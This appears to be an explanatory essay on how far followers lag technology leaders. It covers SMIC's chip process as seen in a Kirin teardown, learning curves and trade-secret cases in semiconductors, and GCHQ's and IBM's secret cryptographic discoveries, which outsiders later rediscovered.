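The analysts photograph the bare chip and mark out its processor cores and memory. They then cut very thin slices through the transistors in two perpendicular directions and image them with an electron microscope. The features repeat at regular distances, called pitches, which together identify the manufacturing process.

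| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | – | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The density figures are weighted averages for two common circuit elements, with 60% of the weight on a simple logic gate and 40% on a flip-flop, which stores one bit. By this measure, N+3 is 5% denser than N6. Both have the same gate spacing, so the difference comes from N+3's shorter cells.

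The measurements also suggest that SMIC probably made the chip's fins by doubling a coarser pattern twice. Older lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, cannot directly print lines as close together as those in N+3. Instead, a manufacturer can print a coarser line, coat both of its sides and then remove the original, which leaves two lines in place of one. Repeating the process leaves four. The fins in the Kirin's processor cores were about 32 nm apart, with uneven gaps between groups, and those measurements alone could also have fitted an unusual process with two different starting patterns. The fins in a nearby block of memory removed most of the doubt, because both sets fitted a single starting grid with a pitch of 128 nm, divided by four.

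A teardown reveals only part of the manufacturing process. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double from quadruple patterning, but not which kind of light had printed a layer. The belief that SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines therefore rests on export restrictions, not on the microscope images. EUV machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and can print finer lines in one step. The microscope images also do not show the temperatures, gas mixtures and etching times that a rival would need.

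Yield also can't be determined from a phone on sale, because the phone contains only a chip that worked. SMIC might have discarded one chip in ten or nine in ten. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 is more expensive and less mature than N6. This is plausible because extra patterning steps require more masks and create more chances of misalignment, but they inferred it from the chip's structure, not from measured costs.

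Small samples are another limitation. The team measured a fin pitch of 34 nm on N6, where the usual published figure is 33 nm, and a pitch of 43 nm on a wiring layer that it expected to be about 40 nm. Even an accurate measurement of one feature can mislead. The lowest wiring layer on N+3 has a tighter pitch than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors, but Intel's process is much denser overall.

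### Why estimates of China's lag differ so much

Estimates of how far China is behind in chips can range from three years to more than ten for the same chip, depending on what is compared. The table uses the Kirin 9030 and N+3 where possible, and counts back from late 2025.

| What is compared | Leader's date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance of the phone chip | Android flagship phones of about 2022 | 3 years |
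| Work per clock cycle of the fastest core | A 2021 design from Arm | 4 years |
| Transistor density | TSMC's N6, 2020 | 5 years |
| Speed of the fastest core | Apple's M1, 2020, is still 57% faster | More than 5 years |
| First FinFET production | Intel in 2011, SMIC in 2019 | 8 years |
| First production with EUV | TSMC in 2019, SMIC not by June 2026 | Over 7 years so far |

Huawei's published roadmap shows a large jump in density in 2031, and Ahmad and Wagner list partial use of EUV as one of three possible explanations. If SMIC did begin using EUV then, its lag in adopting it would be 12 years.

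Chip performance is a poor measure of manufacturing know-how because it also depends on design. In the Kirin 9030, two of the three kinds of processor core did 14% to 17% more integer work per clock cycle than their predecessors, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to better design. The quality of a design can therefore make a manufacturing lag look smaller or larger than it is. Energy use reveals more of the gap than speed does. One of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt rather than 4.5, or about 5.4 times as much work per watt, though some of that difference also comes from Apple's designs.

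Node dates have a different weakness. They mark when a company first ships chips, which can be years before it can make them cheaply and in large numbers. The first date may be all that matters to someone interested in phones, but a government worried about data centers full of AI chips should care more about volume and cost, and the teardown gives no figures for either. If SMIC's yield is low, it lags further behind in volume than in density, possibly by years.

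Huawei plans to bond layers of logic on top of each other and measure density by the area of the whole stack. By this measure, it aims for 295 million transistors per mm² by 2031. The same method gives a theoretical 460 million for a stacked AMD chip of 2026. Comparing Huawei's stacked figure with a competitor's single-layer figure would make the lag look much shorter than it is.

### Lost tools and missing know-how

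SMIC's lag behind TSMC has at least two possible causes. It may not know how to do what TSMC does, or it may know how but lack the machines. Export controls on chip-making tools directly restrict its access to those machines.

Much of chip makers' progress comes from the equipment they buy. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai attributes technological progress in microprocessors to the repeated adoption of better machines from equipment suppliers. If so, a follower can get part of the leader's progress by buying the newest machines, and must find another way to get it if it can't buy them.

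The three steps in the table of process nodes help to separate the causes of the lags, but only roughly. SMIC reached FinFET production in late 2019, about a year before the United States put it on a trade blacklist, so the controls that followed cannot explain its eight-year lag. The 7 nm class did not require EUV. TSMC's original 7 nm process came before its first EUV process, N7+, and Intel reached a similar density without EUV. SMIC's lag at that step was about four years, half its FinFET lag, and therefore probably had more to do with know-how, money and customers than with a lack of EUV machines. SMIC did not develop all of its know-how itself, since TSMC had twice sued it in the 2000s over stolen process secrets.

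TSMC and Samsung used EUV at the 5 nm class but SMIC could not, and its lag is already longer than at 7 nm. The lack of EUV machines seems to have both delayed SMIC's N+3 process and made it more complicated. N+3 reached roughly the density of TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV, five years later and with quadruple patterning on a layer where TSMC needed only double patterning. It also used space-saving techniques that N6 doesn't, such as placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the active part of the transistor.

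Subtracting the four years from the later lag would not isolate the effect of export controls, because the lack of EUV also changed what SMIC's engineers learned. They have presumably gained experience with dense DUV patterning that TSMC never needed for N6, in time they could otherwise have spent learning to use EUV. If the controls ended tomorrow, SMIC would get the machines but would still be years behind in experience with them.

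Ahmad and Wagner think that SMIC can go further with the tools it has. They describe a hypothetical N+4 process with 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. Each of the necessary changes looks feasible alone, but they expect the combination to make this step harder and slower than the one from N+2 to N+3. A further process with power connections on the back of the chip might reach 163.6 million per mm², at still greater cost. If they are right, the controls make it slower and more expensive for SMIC to catch up but don't set a fixed limit on what it can make.

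In 2022 the United States also restricted software for designing the most advanced chips, and Huawei cannot buy the leading American tools because it is on a blacklist. Huawei has still shipped several phone chips designed with Chinese software and made on N+2 and N+3. But the teardown found only one library of standard logic cells in the Kirin, while TSMC offers N6 customers both a dense one and a fast one. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this to SMIC's smaller customer base and its limited software.

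Chinese policy may also shorten the lag for the next follower. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction rather than by choice. AT&T shared the transistor for its own benefit and under some antitrust pressure, but the effect could be much the same, because the second company starts with a working process instead of having to work one out by examining chips. A control aimed at SMIC alone would then achieve less.

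### What the public can use

A public follower has no factory, so the closest it can come to catching up is getting permission to design chips for someone else's factory. This requires a process design kit, which contains the minimum widths and spacings the factory can produce, electrical models of its transistors, and usually a library of ready-made logic cells. Manufacturers normally give these kits only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

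In 2020 Google and SkyWater, an American contract manufacturer, released a design kit for SkyWater's 130 nm process under an open license. The industry had begun volume production at 130 nm in about 2001, so the public got access about 19 years later. In 2022 GlobalFoundries, another contract manufacturer, released an open design kit for a 180 nm process, about 23 years after that generation appeared in about 1999.

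These are disclosure lags, which depend on when a company expects to gain more from openness than from secrecy. Other manufacturers had matched 130 nm long before the disclosure, and customers had been using confidential kits all along.

An open design kit describes how a finished manufacturing process behaves, but not how to carry it out. For instance, how a factory separates neighboring cells can alter the electrical properties of the transistors next to the break, and the kit must model this effect so that design software can account for it. A designer learns the size of the effect but not the sequence of deposition, etching and heating that produced it. A university group with SkyWater's kit can design a working 130 nm chip but must send the design to SkyWater to be made. After 25 years, the public still lacks the know-how to manufacture 130 nm chips.

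## Factory data and court cases on why copying a chip process takes years

A rival that had every manufacturing step in writing would know far more than it could learn from an open design kit, but it could still struggle to make chips cheaply. The written steps list the machines, the settings and the order of operations. The rival would still need practice to get its own factory to produce mostly working chips.

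### Why a recipe is not enough

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, studied how chip companies introduced new processes. Making a chip at that time took more than a hundred steps, such as coating, baking and etching, made up of hundreds of individual operations. Many steps depended on "art and know-how rather than science", so engineers could not easily reproduce them on different equipment or at another site. When chips failed, finding the operation that caused the failure took considerable time.

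Low yields are expensive because the working chips have to cover the cost of the whole wafer:

cost per working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Appleyard and colleagues assumed a wafer cost of $1,000, or about $15 per chip before counting faulty chips. A working chip then costs about $17 at a yield of 90% and $150 at a yield of 10%. Both yields are realistic. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, and that experience can bring this share below 10%.

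Appleyard and colleagues used actual yields to compare eight new processes for making 4-megabit memory chips. One early producer's poor yield added almost $14 to the cost of each chip, making it roughly twice the cost under the best process. The worst process added $1,466 per chip, which implies that only about one chip in a hundred worked. Costs converged somewhat over time, but differences remained after three years. In a wider sample, factories that started with many defects struggled to catch up, especially when making the finest features.

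Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that a company loses some knowledge when it moves a new process to its own factory, because some of what engineers learn while developing the process applies only to the place where they developed it. Transfers went better when the company had a dedicated development facility, close to the factory and with identical equipment. A rival with only the documents will presumably lose much more, because unlike the company, it can't ask the original engineers for help.

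Hatch and Mowery also found that yields rose because engineers deliberately worked on them, not simply because the factory made more chips. A follower can therefore catch up faster by assigning more engineers to run experiments and trace defects. But the supply of engineers is limited, and Hatch and Mowery found that new processes slowed progress on existing ones by drawing engineers away.

### How much firms learn from their rivals

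Irwin and Klenow estimated how much of this experience passes between companies. They used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on seven generations of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory in computers. The data covered 32 firms, with an average of 18 making each type of chip.

Costs fell by an average of 20% each time experience doubled, a measure known as the learning rate. The 28% rate often quoted in earlier studies came from average prices and total output between 1964 and 1975. Researchers need data on individual firms, rather than industry totals, to separate what a firm learns from its own production from what it learns from others.

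Leaving out a term for technical change unrelated to experience, the model has two parts:

c = v × E^(−0.322)

E = Q_own + ⅓ × Q_others

Here c is the cost of making one more chip, and v captures a firm's other advantages, such as its earlier research. E is experience, which combines all the chips the firm has made so far (Q_own) with all those that other firms have made (Q_others). The exponent gives the 20% learning rate, since 2^(−0.322) is 0.80. The one third is rounded, because a chip made by another firm added, on average, 0.28 as much experience as one of the firm's own if it was made in the same country and 0.32 as much if it was made abroad.

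Suppose a leader has made 10 million chips, a follower has made none, and nobody else makes them. The leader's experience is 10 million and the follower's is 3.33 million. If v is the same for both, the follower's first chips cost 3^0.322, or about 1.42, times as much as the leader's. The table shows what happens if the leader made its 10 million chips in a year and both firms now make 10 million a year. Output and experience are in millions of chips.

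| Time since the follower started | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Follower's cost ÷ leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.42 |
| 6 months | 15 | 5 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 20 | 10 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 1.11 |
| 2 years | 30 | 20 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 1.07 |

After six months, the follower has as much experience as the leader had when the follower started. After a year, it has as much as the leader had six months earlier. The follower's costs therefore settle at half a year behind the leader's, although it started a full year late. This lag never closes while both firms produce at the same pace, but it matters less over time because each doubling of experience takes longer than the last.

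A latecomer has less catching up to do in an industry with many firms. If the firms have made 100 million chips in total and the largest has made 20 million of them, a newcomer starts with experience equivalent to making 33.3 million chips, compared with 46.7 million for the largest firm. The newcomer's first chips cost only 11% more than the largest firm's. Irwin and Klenow note that the rest of the world had typically made more than three times as many chips as any one firm. Other firms' production therefore added more to a firm's experience than its own did, even though each of their chips added less. If the same pattern holds today, the small number of companies at the leading edge could be lengthening the lag.

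Firms learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many people at the time believed they did.

### How reliable the estimates are

Irwin and Klenow had no data on what any firm spent to make a chip. They inferred it from the market price and each firm's market share:

cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 is the assumed percentage rise in demand when the price falls by 1%. A firm with 20% of the market would have a cost equal to 89% of the price, and a firm with 5% would have one equal to 97%. These costs are net of the future value of the experience a firm gains by producing.

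A weakness of this method is that anything that shrinks a firm's market share looks like a rise in its costs. In 1986 the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement under which the Japanese government pressed its chip makers to cut output. In the estimates, the agreement has about the same effect as a 25% increase in Japanese firms' costs for two generations of chips, though it presumably did not make their factories any worse.

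The spillover estimate also depends on the assumption about demand. If the assumed value is 1.4 instead of 1.8, a rival's chip counts for about a fifth of a firm's own, and a follower's first chips cost about 1.6 times as much as the leader's. If it is 2.2, they cost about 1.4 times as much. The learning rate for a single generation can be even less stable. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%, while the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. The average across all generations barely changed, so 20% is a reasonable average but an unreliable estimate for any one generation.

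The 1.42 figure also depends on adding rivals' output to a firm's own, as if the two were interchangeable. If the model multiplied them instead, a firm that had made nothing would have no experience and an infinite cost. Irwin and Klenow tried multiplicative versions and reached the same conclusions on their main hypotheses, but the choice between adding and multiplying affects the cost of a newcomer's first chips more than any other figure. Since yields can start at 2% or less, 1.42 is probably too low for a firm new to the business.

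Researchers disagree about how much experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found a sizable effect in only two of seven generations. Seven firms entered the market for 64-kilobit chips without experience of the previous generation, while five established firms left. This suggests that a follower that misses one generation can join the next on nearly equal terms. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that experience carried over throughout for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. Gruber suggests this could explain why Intel led that market for several generations. He agreed with Irwin and Klenow that firms learned mainly from their own production, and that it made little difference whether the rivals they learned from were domestic or foreign.

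More recent data suggest that a manufacturer's experience with one technology also lowers its costs in others. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) finds this in confidential industry data on contract manufacturers from 2004 to 2019, and estimates a learning rate of around 22%. It also finds strong spillovers across borders, and estimated learning is much smaller if the model ignores them.

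Goldberg and colleagues suspect that customers and suppliers carry much of this knowledge. A company that designs chips but has no factory may order from manufacturers in several countries, and works closely with each. Makers of equipment and materials also work closely with manufacturers in several countries. Goldberg and colleagues could not confirm these routes with their data, but if they are right, spillovers depend on companies choosing to cooperate and can stop if they don't. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of its neighbors, which had better access to that technology.

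### TSMC's two lawsuits against SMIC

Spillover estimates measure how much knowledge passed between firms, but not how. Irwin and Klenow point out that joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or conversations between engineers could all produce the same estimates. Court records name people and often give dates, although many of the claims come from one side of the case.

TSMC's *Complaint* (2003) alleged that SMIC had hired more than 140 people from TSMC and its affiliates to obtain TSMC's manufacturing know-how. A Taiwanese court had issued an injunction in May 2002 against SMIC's use of secrets obtained from former TSMC employees, and TSMC said SMIC had ignored it. As evidence, TSMC attached an e-mail in which a SMIC executive asked a TSMC employee for material for training new engineers and for detailed process flows, from 350 nm down to 180 nm, with process targets and types of equipment.

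SMIC's first factory started up very quickly. The company installed its equipment in August 2001, and by December it had qualified production and was making 18 products with four processes, according to Nenni's *TSMC versus SMIC* (2009). In March 2004, TSMC told the court that a former SMIC engineer had estimated that 90% of SMIC's 180 nm logic process came from TSMC. SMIC called the filings a "courtroom smear campaign", the South China Morning Post reported in *Chip rivals step up their court battle*.

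The first suit ended without a ruling on the theft. A federal judge sent the trade-secret claims to the state courts in April 2004, and TSMC and SMIC settled in early 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and the two licensed each other's patents through 2010, according to Design & Reuse's *SMIC Reaches Settlement with TSMC*.

TSMC sued again in August 2006, alleging that SMIC had kept TSMC's information and used it to develop newer processes. A California court found a significant probability that SMIC was using the information at 130 nm and below, according to TSMC's summary of the order (2007). A jury later sided with TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. In November 2009 SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million. It also gave TSMC about 8% of its shares, according to its announcement in Design & Reuse, *SMIC Settles All Pending Lawsuits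 with TSMC* (2009).

SMIC began production four months after its equipment arrived, a far shorter lag than any comparable one in the surveys or the production dates. But it was setting up an existing process with experienced staff and, given the jury's verdict, probably written recipes. The processes in the e-mail were also mature enough for equipment suppliers to know them well. The four months don't include the time between TSMC first developing those processes and the machines arriving at SMIC.

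The time the secrets saved SMIC is hard to estimate, because SMIC also had a license for a 180 nm logic process from Chartered Semiconductor, a contract manufacturer in Singapore, and would probably have made 180 nm chips anyway. TSMC argued that a SMIC chip it had bought and examined looked much more like its own chips than like Chartered's. That is evidence of which process SMIC used, but it doesn't show how much longer SMIC would have needed with Chartered's process. The head start didn't last, as SMIC began making FinFETs in 2019, eight years after Intel.

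### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

Korean prosecutions cover a much longer interval. They concern CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, and an 18 nm DRAM process that Samsung developed in 2016 at a cost of 1.6 trillion won. The recipe reportedly has 615 steps (Chae, 2026, *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*).

Prosecutors say that CXMT had a written timetable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*, the company planned to have Samsung's recipe by September 2016 and key Samsung engineers by October, complete its research by July 2017, and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018.

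CXMT's engineers first tried to write a process recipe from memory. Jeon, a former Samsung manager who worked on equipment investment at CXMT, told the court that the result was poor. Investigators found that in September 2016 Park, a Samsung engineer, copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages before leaving Samsung. CXMT quickly completed the recipe after he joined, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

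In 2018 CXMT ordered the equipment for its production line all at once, for 1.5 trillion won. Jeon testified that no company would take that risk without a recipe that was certain to work, and that he was "100%" sure CXMT's recipe was Samsung's. Chae dates mass production to 2023, when CXMT became the fourth company to mass-produce 18 nm DRAM.

CXMT therefore took about seven years from the copying of the notes to mass production, about five of them after it had ordered its machines. It may have made working chips well before it could make them in volume, and some of the time went on building and equipping the factory. Still, CXMT needed years of work even with a recipe and a team of experienced engineers. In Irwin and Klenow's model, a stolen recipe probably lowers the follower's starting cost, v, but does not add to the number of chips the follower has made.

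Some of the facts are still in dispute. Jeon denied the charges throughout his first trial and received a seven-year sentence in April 2026. He changed his account on appeal, when he had a clear reason to cooperate. Most of the other defendants say they did not know of any theft and that the engineers had combined their own experience and memories. An appeal court sentenced Kim, a former head of development at CXMT, to six years in prison, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent his case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets. Park is on the run in China.

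If, as the defendants claimed, skilled people can rebuild most of a process from memory, hiring those people may shorten the lag almost as much as stealing documents. The engineers' first recipe was poor, which suggests that memory alone was not enough in 2016. But it was an early attempt, and nobody knows how quickly they would have improved it without Park's notes.

Investigators found the evidence by chance in 2022, six years after Park had copied his notes. They were looking into a leak of technology for a different kind of chip-making equipment when they seized a server and found a file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. Without that investigation, CXMT's progress might have been mistaken for the result of seven years of ordinary research. Other companies' progress may also have relied partly on thefts that nobody has found.

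### Leaks that produce no copy

Other leaks never lead to a rival product that researchers could date. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that he had passed secrets about image sensors to Chinese companies while looking for a new job.

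In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged two TSMC engineers and a former TSMC employee who had moved to the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron. The prosecutors alleged that the engineers gave him confidential information to help Tokyo Electron's etching machines qualify for TSMC's 2 nm production. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The alleged purpose was to sell machines to TSMC, so there is no rival chip to compare with TSMC's. TSMC's rivals might still have benefited eventually by buying better machines from Tokyo Electron.

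### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

A single senior engineer can also take know-how to a competitor. Liang Mong-song, a research director at TSMC, left in 2009 to teach at a Korean university with ties to Samsung. His non-compete agreement expired in February 2011, and that July he became a chief technology officer at Samsung, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). TSMC sued Liang but did not sue Samsung.

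The evidence came partly from experts who compared Samsung's and TSMC's chips. CommonWealth Magazine reported that part of Samsung's 28 nm transistors had a diamond-shaped structure like TSMC's, while IBM's equivalent was U-shaped. The experts expected the 16 nm and 14 nm FinFET chips to be so similar that it might not be possible to tell from their structure which company had made them.

Samsung began volume production of FinFETs in early 2015, about three and a half years after hiring Liang and a few months before TSMC. At 28 nm, by contrast, TSMC had gone nearly two years without a challenger, according to a report quoted in MacDailyNews' *TSMC sues former ex-employee over leaking trade secrets to Samsung* (2015). In August 2015, when Liang had been at Samsung for four years and its FinFET chips were already on sale, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working there until the end of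 the year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets.

The timing fits the theory that Liang made the difference, but it also fits a successful research program at Samsung. A skeptical article from February 2015, *Did chip espionage, IP theft give Samsung its 14nm manufacturing lead?*, argued that a modern process needs hundreds of engineers and years of steady investment, which no single person can provide. Similar structures are stronger evidence of copying than similar dates, but Samsung could have seen the structure in a teardown, so the resemblance does not prove that Liang supplied the method for making it.

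Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in November 2017, and the company began making FinFETs about two years later. In a resignation letter that circulated in December 2020, reprinted in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he wrote that he had completed five generations of technology there, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years. He estimated that an ordinary company would need more than ten years. He was in a dispute with SMIC's board at the time, and the company had many other engineers, but the pace was quick for a company so far behind.

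TSMC did not sue over this move, so a list of trade-secret trials would omit it. Such a list would also underrepresent failed transfers, because a company has more reason to sue when a former employee's new firm succeeds. The intervals in court records therefore probably make copying look faster than it usually is.

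## Secret discoveries in cryptography and their public rediscovery

Cryptographers don't need a factory to use a new idea, and someone who understands a cipher can often write a working program for it within days. The knowledge lag and the matching lag are therefore usually much closer in length than in chip making. For much of the twentieth century the leaders were government agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. These agencies rarely publish their discoveries, so most of the evidence on lags comes from papers they later declassified and from ciphers they designed or helped to improve.

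### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and recipient must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. In the 1960s, armed forces struggled to distribute the huge quantities of key material they needed. James Ellis worked for CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected British communications. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, had thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret.

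He changed his mind after reading a 1944 report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. It proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line while the other person spoke, and subtract the noise afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, although the speaker had no secret at all. In January 1970 Ellis proved that something similar was possible for written messages. His proof used three imaginary look-up tables, which an interceptor may also own:

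1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table to get another number, x, and sends x openly.
2. The sender looks up x and the message in the second table, and sends back the result, z.
3. The recipient looks up z and k in the third table and finds the message.

If the tables are large and irregular enough, an interceptor who sees x and z cannot work out k, which is needed to read the message. Nobody could build tables that large, so Ellis had shown that the idea was possible but not how to make it practical. He called it non-secret encryption, but it is now better known as public-key encryption, because the recipient can publish x and needs to keep only k private.

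Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ that year, found a practical method in 1973. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, relied on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from their product is hard. Here is his scheme with very small numbers, where "a mod n" means the remainder after dividing a by n:

1. The recipient secretly picks two primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, n = 35. Cocks required that neither prime divide the other minus one. These two qualify, since 5 does not divide 6 and 7 does not divide 4.
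2. The sender wants to send the number 2, and raises it to the power n: 2^35 mod 35 = 18. The sender transmits 18.
3. The recipient multiplies 5 − 1 by 7 − 1 to get 24, and looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 35 and divided by 24. The answer is 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1.
4. The recipient calculates 18^11 mod 35, which is 2.

An interceptor knows 35 and 18, but needs the two prime factors of 35 to find 11. Anyone can factor 35, but no published method can factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

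Cocks himself decrypted with two smaller calculations, 18^5 mod 7 and 18^3 mod 5, in place of the last two steps. Both give 2, so the message is 2, the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and by 7. This shortcut later became well known among users of RSA, the public version of the method.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, soon described a different approach in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The two sides pass a message back and forth three times, each applying and then removing its own secret power. He later found a simpler version that gives both sides a shared key. They openly agree on a base, such as 2, and a modulus, such as 11. One side picks the secret number 3 and sends 2^3 mod 11 = 8. The other picks 4 and sends 2^4 mod 11 = 5. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power. The first computes 5^3 mod 11 and the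 second computes 8^4 mod 11. Both get 4, which they use as their key.

### Rediscovery at Stanford and MIT

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, presented the general idea of public-key encryption in June 1976. In November they published the same key exchange that Williamson had found. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA in April 1977. In RSA the sender raises the message to a public power that the recipient chooses. Cocks's method is the special case in which that power equals n.

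GCHQ therefore had the idea about six years before the public and a practical encryption method more than three years before. Its lead in key exchange is less certain and could be anywhere from three months to almost three years. Williamson's three-pass scheme dates from January 1974, but he did not write up the simpler version until August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of the simpler version much earlier.

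The agencies soon knew that their secret was out. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's account from the NSA's history center, describes a July 1976 paper in which Ellis wrongly judged that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept practical. They did so about a month later. On 15 October, NSA official Andrew Arenth wrote a memo with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

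GCHQ did not tell the public until December 1997. Ellis had written his history in 1987, but CESG kept it internal. In a preface reproduced in Gutmann (1997), *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, a mailing-list post, CESG said it had come to want more openness and that there had been "no urgency to publish". The disclosure came when Cocks was about to give a public presentation of his solution to a problem that had come up at a recent RSA conference. Outsiders had been using the methods for two decades by then, so the delay from 1977 to 1997 kept no technical knowledge from them.

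The existence of the earlier work leaked. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, but Ellis refused to discuss it.

The dates rest on papers that GCHQ chose to release. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported in 1999 that Judith Field, a historian of mathematics, objected to the lack of original copies, since CESG had put only retyped versions online. But Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim, though he had good reason to be skeptical. According to The Aperiodical, GCHQ later published two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech by its director at MIT.

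### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

The second well-documented secret was a way of attacking ciphers. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES encrypts messages in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds of scrambling. Each round combines half of the block with some of the key bits and feeds the result through eight small tables, called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four.

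DES combines bits using an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two strings differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1100 XOR 1010 is 0110. Differential cryptanalysis uses the fact that an unknown key cannot hide the difference between two messages. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, a member of the IBM team, explained how it works:

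1. The attacker gets a machine that holds the key to encrypt two messages with a known difference.
2. The key cancels out. If the two strings above each pass through an XOR with the secret key 0111, they become 1011 and 1101, which still differ by 0110.
3. The S-boxes change the difference, but not evenly. For one difference going into the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference. An even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give each of them 2 pairs.
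4. The attacker links likely differences from round to round and multiplies their probabilities, which gives the chance that a pair of messages follows the whole path.
5. The attacker has the machine encrypt a very large number of pairs. If a pair ends with the predicted difference, it probably followed the path, and this reveals something about the key.

The best path through DES disturbs three S-boxes in every second round, and survives each such round with a probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir, who developed the attack publicly, found a way to use the path for only 12 of the 16 rounds. It therefore has to survive six times, with a probability of 1 in 234^6, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10^14. This matches their estimate of the number of chosen messages the attack needs. The attack is impractical because the target machine would have to encrypt more than a million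 gigabytes for the attacker.

The IBM team had designed the cipher to resist differential cryptanalysis, which it knew of by 1974 and called the "T attack". One design rule was that no more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference could produce the same output difference from an S-box. Other rules made any path of differences through the cipher involve many S-boxes. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept both the attack and the design rules secret, because the attack worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if they were published. *Data Encryption Standard*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Walter Tuchman of IBM saying that the team numbered its documents and locked them in safes.

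Outsiders rediscovered differential cryptanalysis gradually. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to attack a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without revealing the method, which Sean Murphy and then Biham and Shamir published in 1990. The lag was 16 years, counting from 1974 to 1990. In 1994, Coppersmith confirmed that IBM had known about the method earlier.

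The published cipher gave outsiders part of the secret. By 1976 Hellman and six colleagues had worked out several of the design rules by studying the cipher's substitution tables, called S-boxes. They could tell that the designers had chosen the tables carefully, but not why, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Outsiders took more than another decade to discover the attack that these rules protected against.

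### Clues in other ciphers

The IBM team that designed DES probably did not know the full form of linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui made public in 1993, though the NSA may have known it and kept quiet. The attack looks for sums of input and output bits that agree more or less often than chance. It needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose that text. IBM had required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to such a sum of input bits. Coppersmith wrote that a stronger rule, covering combinations of output bits, would have been more useful, but as far as he remembered it was not among the criteria.

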